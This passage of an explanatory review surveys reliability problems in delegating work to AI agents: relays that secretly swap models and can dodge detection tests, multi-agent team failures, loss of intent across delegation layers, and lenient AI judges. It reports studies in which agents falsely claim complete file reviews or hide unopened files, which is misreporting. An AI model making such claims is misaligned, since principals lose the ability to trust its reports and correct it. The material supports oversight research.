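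The researchers did not choose the relays at random, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between cheap and other relays about 7% of the time. A difference in accuracy does not prove a swap, because a relay may add hidden instructions that change the answers. When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results switched between suspicious and clean, so a customer can't learn much from one check about a relay's results next month.

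Wu and colleagues also mixed genuine answers with answers from cheaper models to see how often their test would detect the mixing. Each simulated check used 125 answers.

| Model requested | Model substituted | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 50% swapped | All swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
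| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2% | 54% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had picked questions that the cheaper models tended to get wrong.

### Cheap tests and how a relay can evade them

Catching a complete swap of one model for another costs very little. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simple prompts that tell a model to pick one option, such as a number or a colour. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the pattern of choices identifies it. With 250 requests, costing between $0.003 and $0.048, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models in the cost analysis. *KBF* (2026), which looks for facts that one model can supply and another cannot, caught all 155 swaps in its trials and raised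 no false alarms in the 16 cases without a swap. It then flagged seven of 28 real connections to relays.

Detecting a partial swap takes more requests. If a relay swaps half as many answers, the difference in the pattern halves and the test needs about four times as many requests. If 250 requests are enough to detect a full swap, a 10% swap would need about 25,000, costing between $0.30 and $4.80, plus a larger sample from the official service. That is much more checking, but the number of requests grows only as the inverse square of the fraction swapped, so it takes far less work than searching for a planted cluster.

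A relay can also defeat the tests by recognising them. If it sends familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, asking more questions of the same kind will not help, because the answers don't show which model handles the customer's ordinary requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one.

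Bills may also lack the information a customer needs to explain a high charge. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, while one relay counted 4,418. At that relay's own rates, the input was about 17 times as expensive, though it still cost less than a tenth of a cent. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the relay's charges matched its reported token counts but could not tell whether it had added hidden text or just inflated the count. If a request passes through several relays, the customer may not be able to tell which one raised the count.

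### Failures in teams of agents

Work can also go wrong when nobody is trying to cheat. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams doing tasks such as coding and mathematics in seven software frameworks. They identified 14 types of failure from a close reading of 150 records. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, gives one breakdown from this work. About 42% of failures came from poor specification or design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from agents misunderstanding one another or not passing on information. The rest involved faulty checking or stopping too early.

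The study used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are much weaker than today's, so the shares may have changed. Its list of 14 types is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 63% belonged to types with no counterpart on the list. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents work for different principals and hold private information, a situation closer to that of a bank and its buyers.

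Teams of agents can also discard correct answers. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects including medicine, finance and coding. Poor group decisions and failures to correct errors were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures began when agents first saw one another's answers. Sometimes the group overruled a minority that was right, and a principal who receives only the final answer would not know that any agent had disagreed.

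### What happens as layers are added

Each layer usually passes on less than it received. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, the main agent receives a report from each sub-agent but cannot see the work behind it. Information can also be lost when an agent delegates a task. In the experiments in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a second agent sees only the first agent's instruction, and that instruction may leave out sensitive parts of the original request.

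*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) studies how much a branch leader must pass upward to preserve the majority view of the workers below. Suppose nine agents, in three branches of three, vote on whether a chemical is safe, and each leader reports only the branch's majority verdict. Four wrong votes can defeat five right ones if two fall in each of two branches. With three layers, eight wrong votes out of 27 can be enough, and with four layers, 16 out of 81.

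A first agent that knew which workers were wrong could therefore decide the result by choosing which group each worker joins, like a seller choosing which derivatives get the lemons. The principal can prevent this without difficult computation by having every leader pass up the number of votes on each side, which preserves the true majority through any number of layers.

Counting votes doesn't help if the workers share a bad source. Kurni points out that a large majority may then reflect a single mistake. Checking only close votes, one of the rules he compares with random checks, would miss that mistake.

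Measurements of longer chains are scarce. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, and calculates that five handovers would lose about 14% and ten about 26%. Real agents might lose more at some steps or correct earlier mistakes at others.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured errors in long tasks, though not in layered work. In simulated work across 52 professional fields, even the best models of the time damaged an average of 25% of a document's content by the end of a long series of edits. The errors were few but severe, and they accumulated without warning to the user. Giving the models tools did not help. A user with the original could compare the two versions, but reading every change would use up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

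### Whether agents admit what they left undone

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in billing software. They compared each final report with a record of the files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

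In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It falsely claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, said nothing about the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Even if the agent had claimed a full review in every run where it opened all the files, 53% of such claims would have been false, so the principal can learn very little from one.

The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

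In a second experiment of 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required the agent to use sub-agents or forbade it. Agents with sub-agents were more likely to open every file. But when they missed some, 83% to 100% of their reports, depending on the model, did not disclose it. For the Claude models, non-disclosure in such cases was more common with sub-agents than without, while for the GPT models there was no significant difference. Claude's developer, Anthropic, acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

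The researchers made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the rates do not apply to all work. The failure is also easy to check if the principal has the records, because a program can compare the list of assigned files with the list of opened ones in a single pass. It is harder for a program to check whether the agent understood the files it opened.

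Training has not yet solved the problem. After an earlier model, o3, made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

### Agents as judges of other agents' work

In a chain of AI agents, the checker is often another agent, and the check works only if that agent can recognise bad work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that language models are too generous when they judge research proposals. On 327 proposals that experts had also assessed, the models approved 91% of the sound ones and 65% of the unsound ones. If half of all proposals were sound, an approved proposal would have only a 58% chance of being sound.

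When told to be much stricter, the models caught 85% of the unsound proposals. But their combined score on sound and unsound proposals rose only from 49 to 57 out of 100, which suggests they also rejected many sound ones.

The models were given the same proposals as the experts, so missing information does not explain the gap. The result also does not show that the task is computationally hard, since the experts could do it. For now, the remedy is to pay for expert review, at least of the most important decisions.

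### Which safeguards have been tested

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating well involves much more than splitting up a task. They say the principal should also match each part to an agent that can do it, make its intentions and each agent's role and limits clear, settle who has authority and who is responsible, and have a way to establish trust. Researchers have tested some of these practices, but mostly one at a time and without long chains.

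| Safeguard | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and code handed over with the report | An auditor's accuracy rose from 51% to 74% | Luo and colleagues |
| Comparing reports with records of the work | Exposed 622 misleading reports in 1,140 runs | Smyth and colleagues |
| Comparing a relay with the official model | Catches full swaps for a few cents, but can miss partial ones | Miao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues |
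| Secure hardware that proves which model is running | Small loss of speed; no test against a cheating provider | Cai and colleagues |

Clear roles seem to help less than one might expect. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that Cemri and colleagues found simple changes to instructions were not enough to fix the failures in their AI teams, which needed deeper design changes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that no agent pass on more authority than it received, but such limits need enforcement. Four of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested sent back requests to use a tool even though the customer had switched tools off. The tool was a harmless dummy, and the researchers' software ignored the requests. A customer's own software can also ignore them, so this safeguard does not depend on trusting the relay.

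A provider can swap models without the customer knowing because the customer has to infer the model from its answers. Secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor, removes that need because it can prove which program and model it is running. In Cai and colleagues' test on one small model, it reduced output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use the hardware. A relay between the hardware and the customer could also alter an answer unless the hardware signs each answer and the customer checks the signature.
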